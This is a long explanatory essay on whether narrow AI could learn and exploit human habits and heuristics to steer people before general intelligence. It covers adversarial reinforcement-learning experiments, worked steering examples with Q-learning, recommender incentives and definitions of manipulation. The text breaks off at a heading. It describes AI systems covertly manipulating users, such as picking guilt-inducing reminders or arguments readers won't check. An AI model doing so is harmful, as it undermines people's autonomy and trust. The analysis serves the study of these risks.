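# Whether AI systems could learn and exploit the operating rules of human cognition before reaching general intelligence

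## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Human behaviour is partly predictable. Someone who reaches for the phone on waking today will probably do the same tomorrow, and a shopper who sees a high price crossed out above a lower one tends to think the lower one is a bargain. Psychologists have described many such patterns, and the companies that run online shops, feeds and games hold far larger records of behaviour than a laboratory could collect. Several writers on AI have concluded that software could find these patterns in the records and use them to steer what people do. They think this could happen well before any machine reaches general intelligence, which means competence across nearly all the intellectual tasks people can do.

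An operating rule of cognition is a regularity in how people attend, learn or choose that holds well enough to predict behaviour from circumstances. Some operating rules are habits, in which a familiar context triggers a response largely regardless of whether the outcome is still worth having, as when someone reaches for the light switch during a power cut. Others are heuristics, mental shortcuts that use part of the available information and err in predictable ways. The crossed-out price exploits one of these. An operating rule can be useful even if it doesn't always hold. A gambler who knows that a coin lands heads 55 times in 100 can make money from it, given enough tosses, and a company with millions of users has enough chances to benefit from a similarly weak regularity in their behaviour.

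### A weak form and a strong form

The claim has a weak form and a much stronger one. In the weak form, a narrow system can bias some choices in some settings. For example, a program might decide when each of two buttons in a clicking game gives a small prize, and its timing might draw players towards the left button. An experimenter can test this by randomly assigning some players to the trained program and others to a schedule that gives the same number of prizes regardless of what the player does. If the two groups made similar choices across many games and many samples of players, the weak form would be false. The number of prizes has to be equal because anyone will press a button that gives more of them, so a program could shift choices that way without learning anything about how people think.

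The strong form of the claim is that narrow systems can find general rules of cognition that hold across tasks and people, and use them to steer people broadly and covertly. Any one of several problems would make it false. The regularities might be local, so that a program that learned how people click in a game can't predict anything about how they borrow or vote. People might notice the steering, or adapt to it so that the effect fades within weeks. Or steering people on important matters might require a grasp of meaning and personal circumstance that only a generally intelligent system would have, in which case the danger is real but comes later than claimed.

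A single well-controlled experiment could establish the weak form, but not the strong form. Establishing the weak form would also do little to support the strong one, since casinos and advertisers have biased some choices in some settings for generations without gaining general control over anybody.

The strong form of the claim is hard to test because the manipulation would be covert, and its most extreme version is almost impossible to test. *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, a pseudonymous forum post, is an example of that version. The author uses "clown attack" to mean making low-status people the visible champions of an idea so that everyone else avoids thinking about it. The author argues that a large platform could discover such tricks automatically, by trying many combinations of posts on millions of users and keeping those that shift behaviour, and that "powerful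 human thought steering technologies have probably already been invented". The author also puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks human minds are safe. But the post infers that these methods are in use from the fact that they are possible, and explains the lack of visible evidence by the secrecy of the people responsible, so nothing could count against the claim. To be testable, the claim has to specify an observable effect, such as a measured difference between people whose feed a company has optimised and people whose feed it has left alone.

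### The five premises

The claim assumes that human cognition has operating rules, and that they are stable enough for a rule found this month to hold next month. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, drew on his childhood as a magician when he told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2019 that a magician can fool an audience of astrophysicists without knowing more than they do, so long as he knows their weaknesses. He said people had worried about the moment when technology would overwhelm human strengths, and had missed the earlier moment when it exploits human weaknesses. The claim depends on that order of events. But the analogy offers limited support, because a magician chooses the stage, the lighting and the trick, and performs it once, while the claim requires rules that keep holding in conditions nobody has arranged.

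Models must then be able to learn these regularities from behavioural data such as clicks, purchases and pauses. A learner model is one trained on records of people's choices to predict their next choice. Harris described YouTube's as a "voodoo doll" of each viewer, built from their clicks and likes, on which the company tests videos to see which will keep the viewer watching. This metaphor doesn't show how accurate the model is. If most behaviour looks random in the recorded data, or if the data contain no trace of the reasons for a click, such a model will stop improving before it is of much use.

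The third premise is that a model that predicts people's behavior can also be used to steer it. This does not follow from accurate prediction alone, since forecasting the weather doesn't change it. Whoever holds the model must also control something that people respond to, and the model must stay accurate in the situations that the steering creates. A model trained on shoppers who saw ordinary prices may become less accurate once the seller starts changing prices to exploit its predictions. Statisticians call this kind of change in a model's inputs between training and use covariate shift.

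Commenters on *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued over this step. One warned that a good simulation of how AI affects people psychologically is also a good simulation of how to use AI to affect them. Someone replied that the simulation would add little, at least for short-term effects, because an unscrupulous company could already optimise directly on its users. Such a company could take a shortcut past the learner model by showing one version of a web page to half its visitors and another to the rest, keeping whichever sells more, and repeating. Vincent Ginis, a professor of mathematics, physics and AI, and Sam Klein, co-founder of the organisation Public AI, describe this approach in a 2026 newspaper piece. They compare clickbait, scams and mass testing to cracking a password by trying combinations, with no deep understanding of how people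 think. The shortcut may be enough for the weak form of the claim but probably not for the strong form, because a list of winning headlines doesn't show why they won, and so gives little help with the next product or population.

Fourth, the objective that developers train a deployed system on must reward exploiting people. Harris blamed the advertising business, which ties profit to the amount of attention a company captures. Ginis and Klein add that nobody needs to intend harm, because an optimisation process running across billions of interactions keeps whatever holds attention, and what holds attention gradually shapes belief. Companies also have an incentive not to exploit their users. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) that if ChatGPT took payment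 to rank a worse hotel above a better one, the damage to users' trust would probably be catastrophic. Altman has an interest in saying so, but his point holds for exploitation that users can detect. It is much weaker for exploitation that they can't. This fourth premise is needed for the claim that narrow systems *will* exploit cognition, but not for the claim that they *could*.

The last premise is that none of this needs general intelligence. In the speculative essay *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that persuasion does not require general intelligence. Weak persuasion tools already existed, and he saw no reason why they could not improve gradually. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) instead describes how a general intelligence could build far more sophisticated and dynamic models of human cognition than current systems can, and so manipulate people in ways that differ in kind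 from today's targeting by personality or emotion. The two views are compatible on the weak form but conflict on the strong form, because if broad steering depends on those richer models, it has to wait for general intelligence.

Ginis and Klein expect skill at influencing people to emerge as a by-product of general improvement in language and reasoning, just as the AI company Anthropic reported that hacking skills emerged in its Claude Mythos model without specific training. If Ginis and Klein are right, a system good enough at influence to satisfy the strong form of the claim might already be close to general intelligence, and it would matter much less that the system came before it.

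The full claim needs all five premises, so it can be no more certain than the least certain of them. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. The premises are not independent, since evidence that models predict choices well is also evidence that choices are regular. The figure should therefore be somewhat higher, but the conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise is likely.

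### Who has made the claim

The claim has no clear originator. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made an early and influential version of it in a 2018 essay, "What worries me about AI". The essay dealt with the power a social-media company gains when it both records what its users do and chooses what they see. Nautilus reported that he considered the danger from Facebook unique, partly because its product was an "opaque algorithmic newsfeed" and it had run large-scale experiments on mood and opinion. Chollet was worried about ranking software that already existed, run by one company whose leadership he distrusted.

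Two years later, Kokotajlo widened the subject from feeds to a range of tools, including chatbots retrained to persuade and a "coach" that would read a conversation and advise a human persuader on what to say next. His main argument was that many persuasive strategies are delicate and work only when tuned to a particular kind of target. No human persuader has the time or the records to do that tuning, but software with access to millions of conversations would have both. He still expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve alongside it, so that society's collective ability to reason would deteriorate, though not massively. This position is between the weak and strong forms of the claim.

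In 2020, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan published an experiment bearing on the claim, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Public discussion followed an announcement in February 2021 by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, where Dezfouli and Nock worked. In the news release from CSIRO (2021), Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" and its implications "potentially quite staggering". Donnellan (2021), in *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, told general readers that a machine had found vulnerabilities in people's habits and used them to steer players in three computer games, but also that the findings were abstract and the situations limited and unrealistic. The engineering magazine *Create* reported a further caution from an interviewee, Liu, that AI could not at that time manipulate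 anyone unless an engineer had developed the algorithm for it. Headlines left out these limits. By November, *Discover* magazine was running Hurt (2021) under the title *AI Is Learning to Manipulate Us, and We Don't Know Exactly How*. The three laboratory games can support at most the weak form of the claim.

In the best-known sentence on the subject, Altman wrote on social media in October 2023 that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and Lee (2023) reported it at the time in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Altman's forecast differs from the claim under discussion here, though people often cite it as the same one. *Superhuman* general intelligence is a later milestone than general intelligence, so his forecast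 could come true even if superhuman persuasion arrived after machines with the general competence of a person. A superhuman persuader might also work by giving excellent arguments, without exploiting the operating rules of human cognition. The post gave no reasons for the forecast.

A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do*, another LessWrong post, expected a different order, with superhuman mathematics and programming arriving long before superhuman persuasion. A training process can check each answer in mathematics, while feedback on an attempt to change someone's mind comes slowly. The commenter then doubted this guess, because language models were already writing good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court. Even if the guess is right, the claim could still be true, since superhuman persuasion could arrive after superhuman mathematics but before general intelligence.

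By 2025 Altman's worry had shifted. He said on Conversations with Tyler that he often thought about a danger that gets little attention, which is that a model the whole world talks to might subtly convince people of something without anyone, or anything in the model, intending it. Cowen answered that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade. His answer is anecdotal but relevant, because a regularity in human thinking that a lecturer cannot exploit over a term of classes may be a weak one.

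More recent writers have borrowed terms from computer security. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* defines cognitive security as people's ability to keep control over their beliefs and actions, and predicts that more and more people will become vulnerable as AI improves, "in the worst case, everyone". One commenter objected that people have never had control over their beliefs, only some influence, which they share with teachers, friends and advertisers. Ginis and Klein treat the brain as a system full of vulnerabilities, but concede that an attack on software makes it depart from its intended function, whereas human thought has no specification to depart from. This makes it much less clear where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins. They also note that software has owners who will pay to defend it, while human attention has none.

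### The machine-learning ideas

Most of the experiments that bear on the claim use a few methods, one of which is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards actions that have scored well. For example, a program that chooses among three headlines and scores one point whenever a reader clicks will come to show the headline that draws the most clicks. In this field, psychologists use reinforcement learning to model how a person learns from wins and losses, and engineers use it to train the adversary, an agent that chooses what a person sees or is rewarded for in order to steer the person's behaviour towards the agent's objective.

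Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps a running value, Q, for each option, and after every try moves the value of the chosen option part of the way towards the outcome:

new Q = old Q + α × (outcome − old Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the value moves toward the outcome. For example, suppose a player can open a red box or a blue one. Both values start at 0, α is 0.2, and a prize counts as 1. A prize in the red box raises red's value to 0.2. A second prize there closes a fifth of the remaining gap, raising the value to 0.36. If the red box is then empty, its value falls to 0.29. When a choice also changes the situation the player faces next, the full method adds the discounted value of the best option in that situation to the outcome.

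Values are not yet choices, since people do not always take the option they rate highest. The softmax rule turns values into probabilities:

P(red) = e^(β × Q_red) / (e^(β × Q_red) + e^(β × Q_blue))

Here β measures how closely the player's choices follow the options' values. If red has a value of 0.36 and blue has a value of 0, the player picks red 75 per cent of the time when β is 3, 97 per cent when β is 10, and 50 per cent when β is 0.

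These two formulas show how a description of learning can be used to steer the learner. Suppose the same player opens the red box six times and finds two prizes. If the four empty boxes come first and the prizes last, red's value ends at 0.36 and the chance of choosing it next is 75 per cent. If one prize comes first and the other last, with the empty boxes between them, red's value ends at 0.27 and the chance is 69 per cent. Only the timing of the prizes differs, so an adversary that knew α and β could search for the timing that best served its objective. This depends on real people learning roughly as the formula describes.

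People often don't choose the way a basic Q-learning model assumes. A player might simply alternate between red and blue, whatever the boxes contain. The model cannot represent alternation, so it will predict this player's choices little better than chance. A recurrent neural network can represent it. The network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps an internal summary, a list of numbers that it recalculates at each step from the previous summary and the newest event. Trained on many players' records, it can pick up alternation, or a tendency to switch after two losses, without a psychologist having specified either pattern. The drawback is that the pattern is spread over thousands of numbers, which makes it hard to interpret. According to Donnellan, the CSIRO team combined a recurrent network with reinforcement learning.

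A language model learns to predict the next word by training on a huge body of text, and fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, specialised set. To fine-tune a model on human choices, a researcher can write an experiment out as prose. The text might describe two boxes, report that the player opened the red one and won a point, and stop where the player's next choice should appear. The training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the word that matches the player's actual choice. Researchers call a model trained this way on choices from many experiments a behavioural foundation model, and it is intended to predict behaviour across tasks.

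Researchers often compare such models by their negative log-likelihood. For each choice, they take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person did, and drop the minus sign. A probability of 0.8 gives 0.22, and 0.5 gives 0.69. A probability of 0.01, which means the model was confident and wrong, gives 4.61. The model's score is the average over all choices, and lower is better.

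Raising e to the power of minus the average score converts that score back into a probability. A score of 0.52 gives e^(−0.52), or about 0.59, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the choices people made. Low probabilities pull a geometric mean down more than they pull down an ordinary average. A model that gave 0.90 to one actual choice and 0.39 to the next would have an average score of 0.52 over the pair.

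The 0.59 is not the share of choices that the model gets right. In a task with two options, a model that always gives one option a probability of 0.785, and is right 78.5 per cent of the time, also scores 0.52. That score is a modest improvement on chance with two options, where random guessing scores 0.69, and a large one with four, where random guessing scores 1.39.

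## How manipulation differs from prediction and persuasion

Suppose a supermarket's records show that a customer buys biscuits most Friday evenings. A program that forecasts next Friday's purchase is predicting what the customer will probably do. If the supermarket uses the forecast only to order stock, it isn't trying to influence the customer. Influence is an attempt to change what someone would otherwise do. The supermarket could use the same forecast to influence the customer, for instance by sending an offer at five o'clock on Friday.

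Rational persuasion influences people by giving them reasons they can weigh. The supermarket might print the sugar content of biscuits next to that of oatcakes. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) also count an incentive as persuasion if the person can turn it down, so a discount on oatcakes also qualifies. Coercion leaves the person only one acceptable option. In the paper's example, the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late. She is persuading them if she argues that summer shoppers stay out longer or offers overtime pay, but coercing them if she threatens to sack anyone who goes home. The threatened employees still understand their situation and reason well about it, but they have no real choice.

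A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or greatly changing what they cost. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, gave the example of a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level. Deception causes a false belief, as when a shop with a full storeroom puts up a "last packet" sign. A nudge need not deceive anyone, since a diner who takes the nearest salad may have no false beliefs about it.

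Manipulation is influence that works in a way the person does not see or would not endorse. It includes nearly all deception and some nudges. A nutrition label is a nudge but not manipulation, because diners can see it, know why it is there and use it to choose better. Placing salad at eye level so that more diners choose it is harder to classify. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) calls this plausibly manipulative because it exploits a bias that diners don't notice, but adds that the benefit may justify it.

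Researchers differ in how they use "persuasion" and "manipulation". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change a belief or behaviour, and treats manipulation as a harmful subset. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts manipulation with *rational* persuasion, which uses honest arguments. A finding that a chatbot is persuasive in the broad sense doesn't show that it manipulates anyone, since it may have given people good reasons.

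### Three accounts of what makes influence manipulative

Many philosophers think that manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without deliberating, though real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a problem with this account. If "bypass" means that no deliberation takes place, a guilt trip isn't manipulation, because its target thinks about the guilt and then decides. If it means any non-rational influence, then putting a graphic picture on a cigarette packet and dressing up for a job interview are both manipulation. The strict reading fits influence through habits quite well, but it fits influence through heuristics badly, because a shopper who compares a price with the crossed-out one above it is still deliberating,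 even if poorly.

Susser and his co-authors instead define manipulation as hidden influence. They argue that people who know someone is trying to steer them can weigh that fact along with everything else, so the decision remains theirs. Sunstein objected that it's hard to say what has to be visible, such as whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology of fear. Susser and his co-authors answer that people can rely on sound assumptions. Most smokers can guess who put the picture there and roughly how it works, so nothing important is hidden. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the pictures to move smokers towards drink, the influence would be hidden. This answer also works for software, because users don't have to understand an algorithm for its influence to be open. The system's purpose and general method only have to be what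 a user would reasonably suppose.

On a third account, manipulation is wrong because of the state of mind it produces. The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulation tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice.

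Two examples from Susser and colleagues show how the hidden-influence account differs from Noggle's 1996 account. In one, friends openly parade martinis in front of someone who shouldn't drink. In the other, friends who know that someone wants to drink less secretly arrange for them to see articles about the calories in alcohol. On the hidden-influence account, only the second group manipulates. Noggle's account supports the opposite judgment, because the open temptation creates a desire the person has no good reason for, while the articles, if accurate, leave the person with true beliefs and a sensible decision.

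Neither account deals easily with nagging, which is open and need not create a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. Susser and his co-authors reply that pressure people know they are under is coercion if they can't resist it, and that if they can resist it but give in, they have acted on bad reasons. Some cases seem to fit neither description. A tired parent who gives in to the hundredth request for a phone had acceptable alternatives and heard no new reason, good or bad. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover such cases by treating manipulation as inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. Whether all pressure works this way is still debatable.

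Accounts of manipulation also differ on who sets the ideals. In Noggle's 1996 version, the standard is what the *influencer* regards as a faulty belief or emotion, while others use an objective standard. A program with no opinion about which emotions are fitting could therefore never manipulate under Noggle's version, but it could under an objective one.

Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, have given up looking for a single condition and treat manipulation as a cluster of features, such as deceptiveness and exploiting weaknesses, none of which is required on its own. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation in conversations with language models, likewise does not require every feature on its list. This approach fits a wide variety of cases, but two people could agree on every feature of a system and still disagree about whether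 it manipulates.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

The philosophical accounts mostly assume a human manipulator. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked what a definition would need to cover manipulation by an AI system whose designers did not intend it. They found that existing definitions draw on four concepts, and considered how to measure each one.

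A system has an incentive to change people if changing them would raise its reward during training. Researchers can look for such incentives with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to connect the system's decisions, facts about its environment and its reward. For example, a recommender might earn reward for every click a user makes over a month. The posts it shows today affect the user's tastes, and those tastes affect next week's clicks, which bring reward. Because a path runs from the system's decisions to its reward through the user's tastes, the system has an incentive to change those tastes. If training rewarded only the next click, this path would disappear, but the system would still have an incentive to grab the user's attention now.

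A system with an incentive to manipulate may have too little data or capacity to act on it, and a program with random settings could manipulate someone by fluke without any incentive. Incentives are still worth looking for, because Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and engineers can change an incentive before any user is harmed. Finding an incentive requires knowledge of the whole training process. A language model can pick up manipulative phrases from novels even if nothing in its objective favours manipulating the reader.

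Carroll and his co-authors say that a system has intent if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that such a system has a mind. The intent requirement is meant to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that do so by accident. Without it, a program that tries messages at random would count as a manipulator if it once sent a cruel one. However, researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

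One promising test is to change the consequences of a behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose a program sends messages that make users feel guilty, and guilty users open the app. Engineers could continue its training in a simulation where guilt no longer makes users open the app. If the program switches to messages that do, its earlier behaviour depended on the effect of guilt. If it keeps sending the same messages, they probably came from something else, such as imitation.

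**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and his co-authors think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that people who know about the influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. The claim about coercion fits poorly with the definition of coercion as the removal of acceptable alternatives. Someone may know that an app exploits their fear of missing out, resent it, and open the app anyway, even though they could easily have left the phone in a drawer. Such cases are a reason to count visible influence as manipulation when people wouldn't endorse it.

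Covertness is also hard to observe. People may be wrong about what an algorithm is doing, and asking whether it changed them can prompt them to say yes. Researchers can instead test how well people understand the system, for example by asking them to predict its behaviour. But few people could predict what a large recommender will show them next, so nearly every recommender might count as covert under this test.

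Manipulation may not require harm, at least if harm means leaving people worse off overall. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, because people tend not to bother changing a default, and some would call this beneficial manipulation. Measuring harm in this sense requires comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened without the system. Comparing people with their earlier selves isn't enough, because people change anyway, and good journalism ought to change its readers' beliefs. For a social-media feed, it's also unclear what "without the system" means. The alternative might be a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. And if users' views would have become more extreme without the feed, somebody still has to judge whether keeping them moderate harmed them.

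Susser and colleagues think that manipulation always harms people's autonomy, meaning their ability to make decisions they can recognise as their own. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that showing a loss of autonomy requires empirical testing. They are right about claims concerning real platforms, because an attempt at hidden influence may be too weak to change anything. Susser and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that manipulation has occurred only if the attempt affected the target's decision. They use "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to have that effect. An investigator can therefore identify such a practice without proving what it did to each user.

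### Manipulation without intent

A program can exploit an emotion without representing emotions. Suppose an app for learning Spanish has twenty reminders, and a program chooses which to send. It scores a point each time a user opens the app within an hour. Most reminders succeed 8 per cent of the time, but one that reads "Your tutor is disappointed in you" succeeds 12 per cent of the time. The program keeps a running value for each reminder, much as the Q-learning player did for red and blue boxes, and gradually settles on that one. None of the twenty numbers it stores represents guilt, though guilt may well be why one of them rose. The training selected the message because of its effect on people. Any guilt users feel is misplaced, because the tutor doesn't exist, and they probably don't know why they received that message.

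One might object that a system that exploits cognitive weaknesses without intending to is optimising, not manipulating. Susser and his co-authors argue that manipulation requires intent because of what people expect. People don't expect deliberate meddling, but they do expect some causes of their behaviour to lie outside their awareness, and these accidental influences don't make them feel that someone else is running their lives.

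The program sends the reminder because it changes what users do, and would have dropped it otherwise, whereas a river's course doesn't depend on its effect on anyone's behaviour. This dependence plays much of the role that intent plays when a person manipulates someone. It explains why the influence persists, and it gives a reason to expect that if an engineer deletes the message, the program will settle on whichever remaining one works best, perhaps one that influences users in a similar way. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that a definition based on an intention to trick people misses cases where the system itself is the source of the manipulation.

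Even humans may manipulate others without fully intending to. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan plausibly manipulates them without consciously meaning to.

The objection is right that optimisation alone isn't enough to make influence manipulative. A program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster also has to select its actions for their effect on people's beliefs. But pupils can consent to that influence, and it works by improving their understanding. A definition of manipulation can therefore use selection in place of intent, but it still needs the conditions about what people see and would endorse.

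A program's designers may be to blame even if the program has no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to stop it from interacting with users in manipulative ways. Under that standard, the maker of the Spanish app can't defend itself by saying that nobody chose to use guilt.

### Where the definitions disagree

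The accounts differ most clearly on cases near the border. The verdicts below assume that selection for an effect can stand in for intent.

| Case | Bypasses reason (strict reading) | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind (objective standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slot machine's fixed payout schedule | Yes, if play has become a habit | Only if players misjudge its purpose or rough method | Yes, if players think a win is due |
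| A welcome reminder timed to a habit | Possibly | No | No |
| Unannounced steering towards a fair split | Depends on the method | Yes | Depends on the method |
| Alarming headlines shown because people click | Usually not | Yes, if readers take the ranking for a guide to importance | Yes, if the alarm exceeds the danger |
| A true argument chosen because the reader won't check it | No | Yes | No |

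A slot machine with fixed odds doesn't learn or respond to the player, so the incentive belongs to its maker, who can choose the payout schedule that keeps people playing longest. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, calls manipulation the business model in much of the gambling and gaming industries. A player who knows that the machine exists to take money, and roughly how it keeps people playing, is not under hidden influence. The same player may still feel sure that a win is overdue, and on Noggle's account that false belief is enough for manipulation if the schedule encourages it. The case also shows that people can build a machine to exploit a rule of cognition that the machine didn't discover.

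A timed reminder also uses an operating rule directly, as when an app learns that someone makes coffee at ten past seven and reminds them then to take a pill. The user asked for help and would not be surprised to learn how the timing works. If the strictest version of the bypassing account classifies this as manipulation because the reminder may trigger the response without any thought, that suggests the version is too strict. It is safer to ask people what they want before the influence begins, because their approval afterwards might be one of its effects. Without a clear request, it is much harder to tell help from manipulation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks don't reliably distinguish helpful support from legitimate persuasion or manipulation by AI agents.

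An agent might also steer people towards an even split of money without telling them, as one did in a laboratory game. The fairness of the outcome doesn't settle whether this is manipulation. On Susser's account it is, because the influence is hidden, though the aim is decent, as with the articles about calories. On Noggle's account it depends on how the agent influences the players. A player's trust is well founded if the agent earns it by behaving reliably, but faulty if the agent uses a few early gifts to create more trust than its later conduct deserves, even though the final split is fair. Under a definition that required financial harm, the case might not count as manipulation, or might count only for the player who would otherwise have ended up with more.

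The alarming headlines are hard to classify partly because it is unclear what the system is doing. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that recommenders have learned to recognise posts that provoke anger or use sensational language, and to rank them higher because they bring clicks. They caution that the spread of such posts also reflects supply, demand and the way people share. If the ranking is responsible, Noggle's account requires a judgement about each headline, because alarm is the right reaction to some news, such as a flood in the reader's own street. The hidden-influence account applies to the ranking as a whole, and depends on whether readers know that it follows clicks rather than importance. If manipulation strictly requires intent, a company that only asked for clicks has not manipulated anyone. That defence weakens once the company knows what its system promotes, because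 it should then expect that continuing will manipulate people.

In the last case, a program has several arguments for opening a savings account and picks the one that a particular reader is least likely to check. Every statement in the argument is true, the conclusion follows, and the savings account suits the reader. The reader ends up with a true belief, unlike someone who is told about real plane crashes to keep them off a flight and gets a false impression of the danger. This is therefore not manipulation on Noggle's account. It is manipulation on the hidden-influence account, because the reader takes the argument as an appeal to their judgement, when the program chose it because they were unlikely to check it. Susser and colleagues raise a similar suspicion about a campaign in Minnesota that told residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes. The figure was true, but its purpose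 may have been hidden.

An experimenter could distinguish a program that chooses arguments only to win agreement from an honest one by adding a false argument that the reader is equally unlikely to check. The first program would use the false argument just as readily.

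## Whether habits, attention and heuristics are regular enough to exploit

A program can exploit a pattern in people's behaviour only if the pattern lasts long enough to use. Some patterns are universal regularities, which hold across people, places and years. For example, almost everyone turns towards a loud bang. Others are local regularities, which hold for some people in one setting for a while, as when the customers of one café buy more cake on wet afternoons. Psychologists have mostly looked for universal regularities, but a company can use either kind to sell its products.

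### Habits

Someone who starts buying coffee on the way to work does it because they enjoy the coffee. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* explains that they learn to associate the action with its outcome and, separately, the context with the action. After enough repetitions, the context alone can trigger the action. *Habits, Quick and Easy* found that exercise, handwashing, smoking and taking medication were all more automatic for people who did them often and in a stable context.

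*Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* found a similar pattern among people building a habit, but they were mostly young and wanted the habit. The researchers caution that phone checking, which can happen every 12 minutes or so, may depend on context differently. This gap matters because phone checking is the kind of habit an app maker would most like to exploit.

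Habits tend to grow quickly at first and then level off. In a 2010 experiment by Phillippa Lally and colleagues, people repeated a daily action for 84 days and reported how automatic it felt. The study's famous figure of 66 days is the median time participants took to reach 95 per cent of their maximum automaticity, but The Behavioral Scientist's *How long to form a habit* points out that it comes from only the 39 whose reports fitted the curve well. A habit that starts from zero would reach that level in 66 days by closing about 4.4 per cent of the remaining gap each day, much as the Q-learning player's value moved part of the way towards each outcome. Individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days, or from about 15 per cent of the gap a day to about 1 per cent, and any estimate above 84 days is an extrapolation. People's habits may therefore follow the same curve at very different speeds.

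Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023), in *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation*, measured habits from behaviour rather than self-reports, using more than 12 million gym check-ins and more than 40 million opportunities for hospital workers to wash their hands. They fitted a separate model for each person to predict behaviour from a long list of circumstances, such as the day of the week and the time since the last visit. The fitting procedure dropped circumstances that didn't improve the predictions for that person. They then tracked each person's predictability over time and counted a habit as formed when it levelled off.

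Gym habits took about six months to form on average and handwashing habits a few weeks, according to Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits*. The time since the last visit was an important predictor for 76 per cent of gymgoers, and 69 per cent tended to go on the same days of the week. But people differed in which circumstances mattered. In the models of individual gymgoers, Monday raised the chance of a visit for 57 per cent, lowered it for 11 per cent and made no difference for the rest. The method gives no margin of error for these individual results, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Katy Milkman, one of the researchers, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *What machine learning reveals about forming a healthy habit* that people varied too much for the team to give a more precise time.

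The study also found that the more predictable gymgoers responded less to a programme designed to make people go more often. Habits should behave this way, but the result complicates the claim that narrow systems can exploit them, because a strong habit is easy to forecast but hard to change with rewards. Exploiting it probably requires controlling the context that triggers it, for example by sending a notification when someone usually picks up their phone.

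Before a behaviour becomes a habit, rewards have more influence on it. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people post on social media in roughly the way that a rat presses a lever for food. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, treating each like as a reward. Animals' response rates typically follow a curve:

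posting rate = k × R / (R + h)

Here R is the rate of reward, k is the person's maximum posting rate, and h is the reward rate that produces half that posting rate. Someone with a k of 10 posts a week and an h of 50 likes a week would post 5 times a week for 50 likes, 6.7 times for 100 and 8 times for 200. This curve fitted the data better than a straight line on all four sites.

Lindström and his co-authors also modelled the gap before each post. In their model, posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing likes. A person who has been getting many likes misses more by waiting, so the best gap is shorter. The model explained the timing of posts better than one without learning for about 70 per cent of Instagram users. Their gaps were about 18 per cent, or eight hours, shorter when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums the difference ranged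 from 8 to 18 per cent.

These records can't show that likes caused the change, since when something interesting is happening in people's lives, they may both post more and get more likes. The researchers therefore ran a 25-minute experiment in which 176 people posted memes and received likes that supposedly came from other participants. Participants waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when it received 10 to 19. The effect is real but modest, given that the average number of likes differed more than threefold. The researchers also sorted the social media users into four groups by how they learned, and one group hardly responded to likes.

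In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 2,696 Twitter users. A model that combined reward learning with habit, the tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace, predicted the timing of posts better than either alone and better than Lindström's model. People who posted more often relied more on habit, as did older people and men. These average differences are of little use for predicting what any one person will do. The correlation between habit and posting frequency was about 0.11, which accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the variation between people, and the correlation with age was weaker.

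### Attention

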